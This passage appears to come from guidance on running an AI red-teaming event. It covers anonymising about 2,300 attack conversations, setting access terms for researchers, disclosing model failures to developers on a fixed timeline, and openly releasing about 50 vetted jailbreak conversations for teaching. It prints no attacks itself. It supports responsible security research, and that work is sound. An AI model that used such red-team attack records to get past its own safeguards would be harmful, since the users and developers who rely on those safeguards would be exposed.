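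Cleaning the data takes longer than an organiser might expect. At three minutes each, one person would need 115 hours to read 2,300 conversations, or nearly 58 working days at a limit of two hours a day. Software can reduce the work by flagging likely names and places. If it flags 460 conversations, and staff read those and a random 300 of the rest, the reading would take 38 hours. If the 300 contain no personal details, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of unflagged conversations that do, so up to 18 of the 1,840 could still identify somebody. That would be too many for open release, but is tolerable if the data goes only to a few dozen researchers who have promised not to identify anyone.

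Researchers who want access should also agree not to pass on the data, use it to train a model to produce abuse, or contact participants. They should delete a conversation when the organiser asks. Late deletion is possible, though not certain, because the organiser will know who holds each copy. Anyone who wants to study the participants themselves should first obtain ethics approval, even if the regulation would not require it for data without names. To avoid excluding independent researchers, the reviewers should judge the project and how the applicant will store the data, and not require a university post.

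Developers should receive their reports within a week of the event. Six months after the event, the organiser should publish the summary, which should name each model and state the kinds of failure, how often they occurred and whether the developer has fixed them. A developer may ask for one further 90-day delay for a particular fault if it explains what it still has to do. The developer cannot veto the summary, and no sponsor should sit on the panel that approves researchers.

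The organiser could also release about 50 conversations openly as teaching examples. Staff would read every line, confirm that the attacks no longer work and ask each author for separate permission. Authors who agree could have their names printed beside their work.
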